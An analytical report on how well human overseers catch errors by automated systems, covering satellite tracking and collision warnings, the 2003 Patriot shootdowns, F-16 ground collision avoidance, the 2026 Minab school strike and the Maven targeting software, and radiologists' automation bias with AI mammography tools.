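Radars, ground-based telescopes and sensors in orbit record an object's direction at a given time. Software compares each observation with a catalogue of known orbits to identify the object. It then updates that object's orbit, checks for signs of a manoeuvre, and projects the orbits forward to find pairs of objects that will pass close together. An observation that matches nothing in the catalogue may come from a new object or from a known one that has manoeuvred.

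Some companies run much of this chain without people. One tracking provider claimed in The Space Review that its process achieves 99% confidence with no human in the loop. The process locates an object in an image, links it to the catalogue, updates its orbit and detects manoeuvres. If the 99% applies to each of those four steps separately, and errors are independent, the whole chain is right about 96% of the time, and about 390 of every 10,000 results would contain a mistake. If it applies to the whole chain, about 100 would. A person could not find these mistakes by rechecking every result.

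Some of these mistakes leave no obvious sign. *Building Trust in Human-Machine Teaming for Autonomous Space Sensing* (Fitzgerald, Morris and colleagues, 2024) quotes an operator who said that the current system would confuse two objects if they changed places between observations. The catalogue would still show two objects in plausible orbits, but with their names swapped, and an analyst watching for a threat could follow the wrong one for days.

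Satellite operators use the results to decide whether to move a satellite. Abbot and Wallace (2007), in *Decision Support in Space Situational Awareness*, describe a warning system that gave operators several weeks' notice of possible encounters. That was enough time to allow for the encounter in the satellite's next planned manoeuvre, or to make a special one to avoid it. Surveillance analysts have a harder job in one respect, because they do not control the satellites they watch and have to work out from sensor data alone whether one has changed its orbit.

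### Trusting the software and trusting the data

An operator may trust the software's calculations but doubt the measurements behind them. In *The confidence deficit in space*, Dan Oltrogge argues that space safety depends on the assumption that orbital data are accurate, timely and complete enough to trust, and says the data need to improve. A NASA white paper (2020) identifies trust as a major obstacle to using data from commercial and foreign sensors that the US Department of Defense has not certified.

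The distinction matters because a low collision probability can mean that the objects will almost certainly miss, or that nobody knows very well where they are. Let *d* be the estimated distance at which two objects will pass and *R* their combined radius. Suppose the error in that estimate follows a bell curve with standard deviation *σ* in each direction across the path. When *R* is much smaller than *σ*, the probability of a collision is approximately

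*R*² ÷ (2*σ*²) × exp(−*d*² ÷ (2*σ*²)).

For a combined radius of 10 metres and an estimated miss of 500 metres, this gives:

| Uncertainty (*σ*) | Collision probability |
|---|---|
| 100 m | about 2 in 100 million |
| 350 m | about 1.5 in 10,000 |
| 2,000 m | about 1.2 in 100,000 |

More uncertainty makes it more plausible that the 500-metre estimate is badly wrong, which raises the probability of a collision. It also spreads the possible positions over a larger area, which lowers that probability. Beyond a certain point the second effect is larger, so adding uncertainty lowers the probability overall.

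An operator who acts only on warnings above 1 in 10,000 would dismiss both the 100-metre case and the 2,000-metre case. The dismissal is safe when the uncertainty is 100 metres, but at 2,000 metres the operator should probably ask for another observation, because better tracking could raise the probability twelvefold even if the estimated distance stayed the same. The software's calculations are correct in both cases, so even perfectly calibrated trust in the algorithm wouldn't help an operator who sees only the probability.

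### Why experience is a poor teacher

Suppose an operator dismisses 1,000 warnings, each with a collision probability of 1 in 10,000. The expected number of collisions is

1,000 × 1/10,000 = 0.1.

There is about a 90% chance that none of the dismissals ends in a collision. The operator will almost certainly feel the decisions were sound, and may start to think the warnings are exaggerated.

That record is weak evidence of whether the software is right. The chance of seeing no collision would be 99% if the software overstated every risk tenfold, and still 37% if it understated every risk tenfold. To be 95% confident that the true risk was no higher than 1 in 10,000, the operator would need about 30,000 dismissals without a collision, or around 16 years at five a day.

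These differences can change what the operator should do. If a collision would cost $100 million and a manoeuvre costs $5,000, moving is worthwhile when the probability of collision is above 1 in 20,000. The operator should therefore move if the true risk is 1 in 10,000, but not if it is 1 in 100,000. Yet 1,000 dismissals without a collision are almost as likely at either risk. The $100 million figure excludes the harm that debris does to other satellites, which would justify moving at lower probabilities.

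MITRE's *Human Factors for Space Operators* (2025) contrasts satellite operations with aviation, where research on human error has often followed disasters. Learning that way is too dangerous for satellite operators, because one mishap in orbit has lasting consequences for everyone else's safety.

Space surveillance operators have a better source of feedback than collisions. Sensors keep observing most objects after a predicted approach, so analysts can compare where the software expected an object to be with where it was. If the software gives regions that should each contain the object 95% of the time, about 950 of 1,000 later observations should fall inside them. If only 700 do, the stated uncertainty is too small, and the organisation has learned this without losing a satellite. This comparison tests the software's predictions, but testing the operator still requires something like seeded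 errors, such as a practice warning based on a known tracking mistake.

### What operators wanted from MACHINA

Research on how far space surveillance operators trust their software seems thin. The AMOS Conference's *2016 Technical Papers*, the programme of a space surveillance meeting, lists *Assessment for Operator Confidence in Automated Space Situational Awareness and Satellite Control Systems*, by Joe Gorman, Martin Voshell and Amy Sliva of Charles River Analytics. The entry gives only the title, authors and six keywords, including "trust" and "cognitive engineering". It describes no methods or results, so it shows only that researchers had taken up the question by 2016.

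Operators can also leave good software unused for reasons unrelated to trust. In *Human-system interfaces for space cognitive awareness*, John Ianni of the US Air Force Research Laboratory blames lack of time, limited human attention, and tools that have poor interfaces and do not work well together. He warns that some excellent tools might never enter operational use.

Interviews by Fitzgerald and colleagues give a more detailed account of what operators want from MACHINA, a US Space Force prototype that schedules telescopes. An operator enters an objective, such as tracking one satellite in a high orbit, with start and end times and a priority. Software agents turn the objective into instructions about the target, then into requests for particular telescopes. A scheduler arranges the requests to maximize the schedule's score on an adjustable formula.

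The interviewees were people who tested MACHINA during its development, members of a unit that watches for threats to important satellites, and an operator from a telescope network that tracks distant objects. There were only seven or eight of them (the paper gives a total of eight but lists seven), and their experience ranged from nine months to 40 years. The hour-long sessions used cognitive task analysis, a way of interviewing experts about how they make difficult decisions. Interviewers asked, for example, how operators anticipate what a satellite will do next and whether they set automatic alerts. The researchers drew 22 requirements for the system from the interview notes and published some of them.

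Many of the requests were for help understanding a schedule before relying on it. One operator wanted a button that would play a draft schedule forward, because observations often fail for reasons users can't see. Others wanted to know which objectives had produced the schedule and the system's level of confidence in it. They also asked for each object's past manoeuvres, the time since its last observation, and how often the system had fallen short of the required observation rate.

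Four members of the threat-watching unit drew their ideal screen on a whiteboard. A scrolling timeline showed completed observations in green and missed ones in red, and clicking on an object brought up details such as the weather at the telescope. Operators could choose which missed observations should trigger an alert, which is important because misses are routine.

The interviewees did not want MACHINA to set priorities. "I don't want MACHINA generating priority itself," one said. Fitzgerald and colleagues explain that people may know about political events or a change in the commander's intentions that the system has no access to, which is a strong argument for human authority over priorities.

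Another operator wanted to approve every schedule before it ran. Outside information is also a reason for this, but approving a whole schedule can easily become a rubber stamp. A worldwide schedule may contain far more requests than one person can inspect, and the best possible schedule is so hard to compute that the operator has no ideal to compare it with. An operator who knows that one satellite has become urgent can check whether the schedule covers it, but is much less likely to notice a poor choice of telescope for the hundredth routine observation.

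Fitzgerald and colleagues did not measure a catch rate, and their interviews can't show whether the requested displays would help operators find errors. Some interviewees had worked on MACHINA's development, and most of the others were future users describing what they expected to need. Measuring a catch rate would also require defining a wrong schedule, and Fitzgerald and colleagues note that no single measure captures how good a schedule is. Tracking errors are easier to define. MACHINA's testers already measured how often the software linked an observation to the wrong object, so a later study could show operators some of those wrong links and count how many they noticed.

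### Satellites that manoeuvre automatically

Some satellites, including those in SpaceX's Starlink, the largest fleet, now avoid collisions without waiting for a person to approve each manoeuvre. Mekhi Dhesi of Astroscale, a debris-removal company, expects other operators to need similar automation. In an article by Kratos, which sells satellite ground systems, Dhesi predicted that operators would soon have to make several avoidance manoeuvres a day, more than people could handle manually. Both companies would benefit from more spending in this area, but the reasoning is plausible, since the number of pairs that could collide grows roughly with the square of the number of objects.

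In an automated fleet, people choose the rule that decides when a satellite moves. A rule can carry a large risk even when every decision made under it looks reasonable. Suppose the rule is to dismiss any warning with a collision probability below 1 in 10,000, and the fleet receives 20,000 such warnings a year about separate encounters, with an average probability of 1 in 100,000. The expected number of collisions from these encounters is 0.2 a year, or one every five years. An operator who reviewed the warnings one at a time might approve every dismissal without noticing the total risk.

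Reviewing the rule solves part of the feedback problem because the company doesn't have to wait for a collision. It can apply several thresholds to last year's warnings and compare the number of manoeuvres and the remaining risk under each. The comparison still relies on the calculated probabilities, so poor orbital data would distort it. A person might also improve on the rule in a particular case if they have information that the software lacks, such as another operator's plan to move. Without such information, cancelling manoeuvres because they look unnecessary would mostly save fuel while increasing risk.

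*The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) describes a prototype that gives the operator control over both rules and individual decisions. A neural network steers the spacecraft within safety and mission limits that the operator can rank and adjust. The operator also states preferences, such as saving time or fuel, sees the predicted path for several options, and either picks one or enters a manual plan. The designers hope this will produce calibrated trust but acknowledge that they need further research to find out whether it does.

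### How many objects one person can oversee

The US Space Force has to decide how many objects to assign to each operator. *Cognitive Limits on Simultaneous Control of Multiple Unmanned Spacecraft*, a review for the US Defense Intelligence Agency, addresses a similar question using research on air traffic control and on piloting several unmanned vehicles. Air traffic controllers keep what they call "the big picture", a mental record of each aircraft's identity, position, mission and direction. Nobody could do this for thousands of orbiting objects, so an operator with that many depends on software to choose the few that deserve attention and will probably miss a problem that the software does not flag.

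The limit therefore depends less on the number of objects than on how many alerts they generate and how long each takes to investigate. Suppose one operator oversees 300 objects that together produce ten alerts in an eight-hour shift, and each alert takes 15 minutes. That is two and a half hours of work, so the operator appears able to oversee more objects. But if a satellite breaks up and 100 of the objects need checking within an hour, checking them all would take the operator 25 hours.

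Bracken, Farry and colleagues (2015) describe space surveillance staff as facing long periods of low workload, then sudden bursts of activity. Bainbridge would expect attention to fade during the quiet periods, and the bursts leave staff little time to recover a sense of what is happening. Staffing based on average workload would address neither problem.

Pat Biltgen of the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton argued in Defense One (2025) that highly distracted human monitors could make a capable automated system less safe. In his hypothetical worst case, a tired, isolated operator has too much data to make a good decision but still has the authority to make it. The Space Force could test this in a simulator by gradually giving operators more objects, including sudden bursts of alerts, and recording when their catch rate falls. It should also compare their decisions with the software's own, because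 an overloaded operator may begin to spoil good recommendations before the catch rate reaches zero.

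## Air defence, targeting and other military decision aids

A satellite operator may have weeks to act on a collision warning, but an air defence crew may have a minute to decide whether the object on their screen is an enemy missile or a friendly aircraft, and waiting too long could kill them. The crew can have full authority to reject the software's classification and still have no good way to tell that it is wrong.

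### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and shoots them down with its own missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their radar screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming at them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, an electronic signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

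The inquiry found many faults that preceded that minute. Patriot's software recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and other features, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The inquiry board thought the criteria should have reflected the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave the pilot and navigator no warning. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the battery crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace and could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

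The board also criticised the crew's training, which taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training covered generic threats but not how to spot false alarms. Caplin (2004), the minister who reported the findings to Parliament, said no single cause was to blame.

On 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18C returning to its aircraft carrier, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, The Register (2004) reported. In a third incident, a battery mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which bombed the radar, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*.

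The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on Patriot's performance in January 2005. SpaceNews wrote that the board thought the systems had too much autonomy and that operators should have had a greater role in choosing targets. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* noted that the board also blamed poor identification of friendly aircraft, which it called "not exactly a surprise". Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reported that an Army briefing had already found that too few aircraft were positively identified in earlier exercises and had recommended operating Patriot manually.

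The Defense Science Board used "autonomy" to mean that the software did too much of the deciding, while the British inquiry used it to mean that the battery was operating without proper links to its headquarters. These problems need different remedies. More manual control alone might not have saved the Tornado, because the battery's crew launched the missile themselves.

### Authority without a practical chance to use it

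The Patriot crew could have held their fire, and the British board concluded that the software would then probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew had little reason to wait. The software had already based its classification partly on the missing IFF reply, so checking for it again gave them almost no independent evidence. Waiting might also have got them killed if the classification was right.

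One good reason for doubt was that real threats were rare, so most alarms could be false even if the software was very accurate. If it mislabels one friendly flight in 10,000 as an anti-radiation missile, then 20,000 flights produce two false labels. If the enemy fires one real anti-radiation missile in the same period, two of the three missile labels are false. A crew would hesitate if they knew this, but would fire if they knew only that the software hardly ever mislabels a friendly aircraft.

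When a crew has only a minute to respond to an apparent missile, most of the useful review has to happen before the engagement, when the classification criteria, rules of engagement and training are set. To have a practical chance of stopping a mistake in that minute, the crew need evidence that the software has not already used, and rules that let them act on a doubt.

### Experiments on aircraft and convoys

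Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how people respond to advice in a simplified version of the Patriot crew's task. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan, had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They did five untimed practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft whose features were partly or entirely hidden. In most of these ten rounds, they then received advice from a supposed human analyst or AI algorithm and could switch their answer. The instructions described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing. Horowitz and Kahn chose at random whether the advice was right.

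Participants switched answers in 23% of the rounds with advice, but they had a reason to switch only when the advice contradicted their first answer. If half of the recommendations were wrong, about half would have contradicted the first answer, regardless of the participant's skill. Participants therefore probably switched in nearly half of the disagreements.

How often participants switched to the AI's answer varied with their background in AI. The study measured this background through a short quiz, how much participants had heard about AI, and their experience with coding and AI applications. The predicted switching rate was 20% for people with the least background, peaked at 25% for those with some, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as slight algorithm aversion among beginners, automation bias among people who know a little, and more balanced reliance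 among the most knowledgeable. Few participants scored near the top of the background index. Three-quarters scored below about 0.31, and the highest score was 0.86.

Like an override rate, a switching rate doesn't show whether the changes were right. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to take advice. Among those who got fewer than three practice rounds right, the share of switches that corrected a mistake, instead of replacing a right answer with a wrong one, rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. Knowing more about AI may have helped them choose when to accept its advice.

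In the second experiment, reported in *Differences in Trust between Human and Automated Decision Aids*, Pearson, Welk and colleagues asked 126 undergraduates to choose the safest of three routes for a military convoy through a hostile city. An automated tool, a map of past bomb attacks and enemy territory, pointed to one route, and an intelligence officer in a 30-second video recommended another. Students who found the task more demanding trusted the map less, and those who thought the situation riskier trusted the officer more. Neither workload nor risk significantly affected which advice they followed.

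These are correlations, since the researchers did not vary workload or risk but asked students about both afterwards. The workload questions also fitted together poorly as a single scale. An earlier experiment by Lyons and Stokes, with 40 people, found that people relied more on automation when risk was higher. Pearson and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because the earlier experiment measured reliance, while the differences in their own study were in trust.

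The survey experiments with members of the public can suggest what to test in a crew simulator, but they can't show how often a trained crew would catch a wrong classification. Horowitz and Kahn argue that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, and that there is no reason to expect them to differ from the public on this task. That is plausible for a general reaction to the word "AI", and earlier research found complacency among experts as well as novices. It is much less plausible for how often a Patriot crew would accept a wrong classification. The British inquiry blamed training, firing doctrine and rules of engagement, none of which applied to the survey participants, who also didn't think that a missile was about to hit them.

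### When the machine overrides the pilot

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System reverses the usual roles by having software correct the person. Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented or have passed out under high acceleration. When a crash is imminent, the system takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity, then returns control to the pilot. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) explain in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* that earlier systems only gave warnings, which were prone to false alarms and useless to an unconscious pilot.

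For this system, a false override is a *nuisance activation*, a recovery the pilot did not need. To find out when pilots would object, the developers had test pilots fly towards terrain, pull up at the limit of their own comfort and rate their anxiety. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, by Koltai, Ho and colleagues, reports that the resulting design triggers a recovery when only 1.5 seconds remain to avoid hitting the ground.

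Because the system acts so late, it can more easily detect when a pilot is in trouble. An alert pilot would almost always have pulled up by then, so a failure to do so is strong evidence that something is wrong. The Patriot software had no comparable signal, since a friendly aircraft on a normal descent could look like a missile.

Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that the system's avoidance of false alarms did the most to build their trust. Experiencing its recoveries first-hand in flight tests was another important influence. The pilots liked that the manoeuvre was the one they had learned in training. Two arrows on the display that move together as a recovery approaches helped them anticipate it. These pilots worked with the system during its development and saw it perform in planned tests, so squadron pilots might come to trust it more slowly.

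Pilots can switch the system off, so those who distrust it could lose its protection entirely. Koltai and colleagues heard that some decision-makers still believed good pilots don't crash and would not need it. Too much trust is also dangerous. The designers aimed to prevent up to 98% of the kinds of crash that had happened in the past, and a pilot who expects the system to work every time might fly closer to the ground. The pilot's main decision is whether to leave the system on, and it is made before the flight, when there is time to think.

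### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that 156 civilians died, including 120 children, though other counts differ somewhat. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Commercial satellite images show that walls separated it from the compound by 2017, and a 2018 image shows a soccer pitch and play markings. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Military Times, 2026) notes that the school also had its own website.

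US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources and helps select targets. Military Times reported that Maven used Anthropic's AI model Claude to rank targets and draft legal justifications for strikes. None of this shows what either system did with the Minab site.

The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike. A United Nations fact-finding mission attributed it to the United States and found that the US had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. The Pentagon had not published its own investigation by 26 November 2026, according to O'Connor.

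Most of what is public about the review comes from anonymous officials. In the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation, officials involved in the Pentagon inquiry gave this account:

- The military's records still classified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst had noticed changes there as early as 2019, but logged them in a system with no connection to the main targeting database.
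- The order for an overwhelming first attack shortened the time for finalising targets. Maven reduced much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes.
- Some staff at US Central Command, which carried out the strike, expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. The officials did not know why.
- Staff cuts had reduced Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed the site.

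A Palantir spokesperson, quoted in the Los Angeles Times, denied that the company had to answer for the data fed into Maven or for spotting flaws in it. The spokesperson added that nothing showed the software had caused the error. An unnamed source said that the company has since added a function to Maven that looks for such problems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*

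Former military officials quoted by Military Times blamed humans, not AI, because people had given Maven outdated information. Even if they are right, review is partly meant to catch such errors. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to check that targets are legitimate.

If the officials' account is accurate, the reviewers in the Minab case had a much better chance of catching the mistake than the Patriot crew did. The school was not moving, and anyone who looked could have found evidence that contradicted the database. If checking a site against recent images took half an hour, checking 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or a little over six working days for a team of ten and more than 60 for one person. The time pressure came largely from choices about staffing and the date of the attack. Commanders may have had military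 reasons for speed, but they could have added reviewers or approved fewer targets for the first day.

### Records that would show whether review worked

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said humans kept the final authority over what to attack, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026). More than 120 members of Congress asked whether a human had verified the accuracy of the target, which is a more useful question because a signature on the file would not show that anyone had done so.

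Investigators would need the file as each reviewer saw it, including the dates of the newest image and the last check that the site was still military. They would also need Maven's original output, any text Claude drafted, and a log of what each reviewer opened before approving the target. If nobody opened a recent image, the check did not happen. If someone did and still approved the strike, investigators should ask whether the reviewer misread the image or lacked the time or authority to object.

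To judge the whole review process from more than one file, the Pentagon would have to count the targets that reviewers rejected or changed on the first day and find out how often they were right. If, for example, reviewers removed 80 proposed targets and 60 turned out to be civilian sites, the review prevented many mistakes, even though it missed the school. If they removed none, and later checks found other sites with outdated records among the approved targets, the review was close to a rubber stamp.

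The Pentagon should also have analysts re-examine a random sample of approved targets, using images from before the strikes and without seeing the original classification. Even if they found no errors in 300 targets, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 1%. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that no one checks the answer afterwards. A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the House Armed Services Committee the final Minab report within 30 days of completing it, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. That report could explain one failure, but measuring the share of errors that reviewers catch would require records from the other targets too.

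## Radiologists reading scans with AI

Breast screening programmes routinely store each radiologist's decision and later learn which women had cancer. Researchers can use these records to measure how often radiologists correct an AI's errors, and similar records would show whether military reviewers catch mistakes. However, the best-known trials of AI in screening measure something else.

### How a screening programme learns of its mistakes

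Germany offers mammograms (X-rays of the breasts) to women aged 50 to 69 who have no symptoms. Under *double reading*, two radiologists examine each woman's four images independently. If either sees something suspicious, they discuss the case with a head radiologist. If the suspicion remains, the programme *recalls* the woman for more tests, such as an ultrasound scan. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women who went through this process. For every 1,000 women, the programme recalled about 42, took biopsies from ten and found cancer in six.

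The other 36 recalls were false alarms, which doctors usually identify within weeks. Missed cancers take longer to discover. An *interval cancer* is a cancer that doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next mammogram is due. Readers missed some interval cancers, but others grew after the mammogram or didn't show up on it.

Long follow-up gives a more accurate count of the cancers that screening misses. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) tested Google's AI on 115,973 old mammograms from Britain's National Health Service (NHS), with 39 months of follow-up. The AI flagged 54.1% of the cancers, while the first radiologist had caught 43.7%. The AI also flagged a quarter of the interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings), compared with about 6% of women without cancer, which suggests that many of the missed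 tumours had left some sign on the mammogram.

### Radiologists given wrong advice

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested what happens when the advice is wrong. They asked 27 radiologists to assign 50 mammograms to BI-RADS categories, a standard classification that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a category that the radiologists believed an AI had suggested. The suggestions for the first ten mammograms were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. The researchers attached a wrong suggestion to 12 of the next 40.

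| Radiologists | Correct when advice was right | Correct when advice was wrong | Implied accuracy on the 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column applies each group's two rates to the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have scored 28 out of 40, or 70%. The very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years' experience (RSNA, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, 2023), beat that score by about half a mammogram. The other two groups would have done better by accepting every suggestion. Inexperienced radiologists corrected about a fifth of the wrong suggestions but also replaced about a fifth of the right ones with wrong answers.

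The radiologists may have rejected more of the wrong suggestions than the table shows, because anyone who replaced one wrong category with another was still counted as wrong. They also never read the mammograms without advice, so the experiment can't show how many of their mistakes they would have made anyway.

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten NHS screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases alone and then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. The AI missed the cancer in 14 cases. The median reader found 71% of those cancers alone (about ten) but only 39% with the AI (five or six). Because the readers had found many of these cancers alone, a lack of skill probably doesn't explain most of the drop. However, everyone used the AI in the second round, so rereading the cases may explain part of the change.

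In another 14 cases, the AI had marked something suspicious in a woman without cancer. Readers correctly cleared 39% of these women with the AI's help and 21% without it. One mammogram, reproduced in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, may show why. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked it as suspicious when working alone, but only two did with the AI, even though the AI displayed three marks. Those marks had suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, and the low scores may have reassured the readers. If so, readers were using the AI's confidence as well as its marks, which helped them clear healthy women but made them less accurate when the AI had overlooked a tumour.

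### What a reading experiment leaves out

A catch rate from a test set does not transfer directly to a clinic. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that Dratsch and colleagues measured responses to a simulated product rather than a tool in daily use. Nearly a third of the simulated product's suggestions on the test mammograms were wrong. Radiologists who met so many errors in a real clinic would probably come to distrust the tool, but they would also have more practice at spotting its mistakes.

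Cancer is also far more common in these experiments than in screening. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used equal numbers of mammograms with and without cancer, while German screening finds about six cancers per 1,000 women. Because of the prevalence effect, radiologists probably miss fewer tumours in such a test than they would in a clinic. They also know that no patient will suffer if they are wrong, and in the Dratsch experiment they had no colleague to discuss a doubtful case with.

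The effect of experience may depend on the task. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging blood vessels in brain scans. When the AI raised a false alarm, the share of scans rated unremarkable fell from 63% to 23% among inexperienced readers but stayed at 63% among very experienced readers. Each group supplied only 30 readings of these cases, so the result is weak evidence that experience fully protects readers. Even so, experts may find it easier to dismiss a mark on healthy tissue than to notice an unmarked tumour.

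### Why good predictions did not help radiologists

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment with 227 radiologists and chest X-rays from 324 patients. The researchers independently varied whether the radiologists saw AI predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. The radiologists estimated the probability of each abnormality and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Five chest specialists, who saw both the X-ray and the history, supplied the answers the researchers treated as correct.

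The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but did not improve their accuracy on average. Their accuracy improved when the AI predicted with high confidence that an abnormality was absent, and worsened when its prediction was uncertain. Giving the radiologists the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced their average error by 4%.

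Agarwal and colleagues traced the lack of improvement to two mistakes in how radiologists combined the AI's opinion with their own. They gave the AI too little weight, and they treated its opinion as independent evidence even though the AI had looked at the same X-ray. The model that best fitted their estimates was

log-odds with AI = 0.88 × log-odds alone + 0.26 × AI evidence,

where the odds are the probability of an abnormality divided by the probability of no abnormality. The AI evidence is the log-odds of the AI's prediction minus the log-odds of the abnormality's overall frequency. An ideal reader would give both terms a weight of 1, but would count only the evidence that the AI added to what the reader already knew.

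Suppose 15% of patients have a certain abnormality. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the probability at 30%. The AI detects only the same shadow and also gives 30%. The radiologist has learned nothing new and should stay at 30%. A radiologist who treated the AI's estimate as fully independent evidence would go up to 51%. With the weights from the experiment, the radiologist goes up to about 37%.

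That rise can change the patient's care. The median radiologist in the experiment treated a missed abnormality as twice as bad as a false alarm, which makes follow-up worthwhile when the probability of an abnormality is above 33%. Counting one shadow twice leads the radiologist in this example to order follow-up instead of sending the patient home. Giving the AI more weight, as a trainer might recommend after seeing how accurate it is, would make this mistake worse.

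### Giving each case to the AI or the radiologist

Double-counting is also why dividing cases between radiologists and the AI can work better than joint reading. When the AI predicted with high confidence that an abnormality was absent, it did better alone than radiologists who saw its prediction. When its prediction was uncertain, radiologists did better than the AI, and better without its prediction than with it. Radiologists also took about 4% longer with the AI.

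Agarwal and colleagues calculated whether each case should go to the AI, a radiologist, or a radiologist with AI help. For one abnormality, a clouding of the lungs, the AI should decide nearly every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If a missed diagnosis is costly enough, radiologists should read 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. If radiologists correctly combined the AI's prediction with their own judgment, the best policy would have them read many more cases with AI help.

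This is a calculation from experimental data, and no hospital in the study ran such a system. It covers one abnormality at a time, while a real X-ray may show several. Radiologists who know that the AI has handled the easy cases may read the rest differently. Nobody would review the cases the AI decides alone, so a hospital would have to re-examine a random sample of them to find the AI's confident mistakes.

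### An AI that checks the radiologist

In the German PRAIM study, Eisemann and colleagues followed an AI system in ordinary use at 12 screening sites from July 2021 to February 2023. The software, made by the company Vara, tags the least suspicious scans as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. It also has a "safety net", an alert that appears only if a radiologist calls a scan normal when the AI has rated it highly suspicious. The alert marks the suspicious area and prompts the radiologist to reconsider.

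The safety net uses the AI as a second check on the radiologist. Because radiologists commit to an assessment before seeing the alert, it also records their first assessments, which are usually hard to obtain in real workplaces. Among 260,739 women in the AI group, the AI flagged 3,959 scans as suspicious enough for an alert, and radiologists saw the alert in 2,233 cases. They changed their assessment in 1,077 of those cases (48%). The programme then recalled 541 of the women and found 204 cancers.

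About one displayed alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis, a high yield for scans that a radiologist had just called normal. Eisemann and colleagues write that the programme would otherwise have missed these cancers. That is probably true of most of them, though the second radiologist might have caught some. The radiologists also rejected 1,156 alerts. It will become clearer whether they were right after two or three years of follow-up, when some of the women may have developed interval cancers.

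After statistical adjustment, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the comparison group, with slightly fewer recalls in the AI group. The adjustment more than doubled the difference in detection, as the unadjusted rates were 6.4 and 6.0. Radiologists chose which software to use for each scan, and some read the "normal" scans in Vara's viewer before switching to their old software for the rest. This put more of the suspicious scans in the comparison group. Eisemann and colleagues, some of whom work for Vara, had to change their analysis plan to correct for it.

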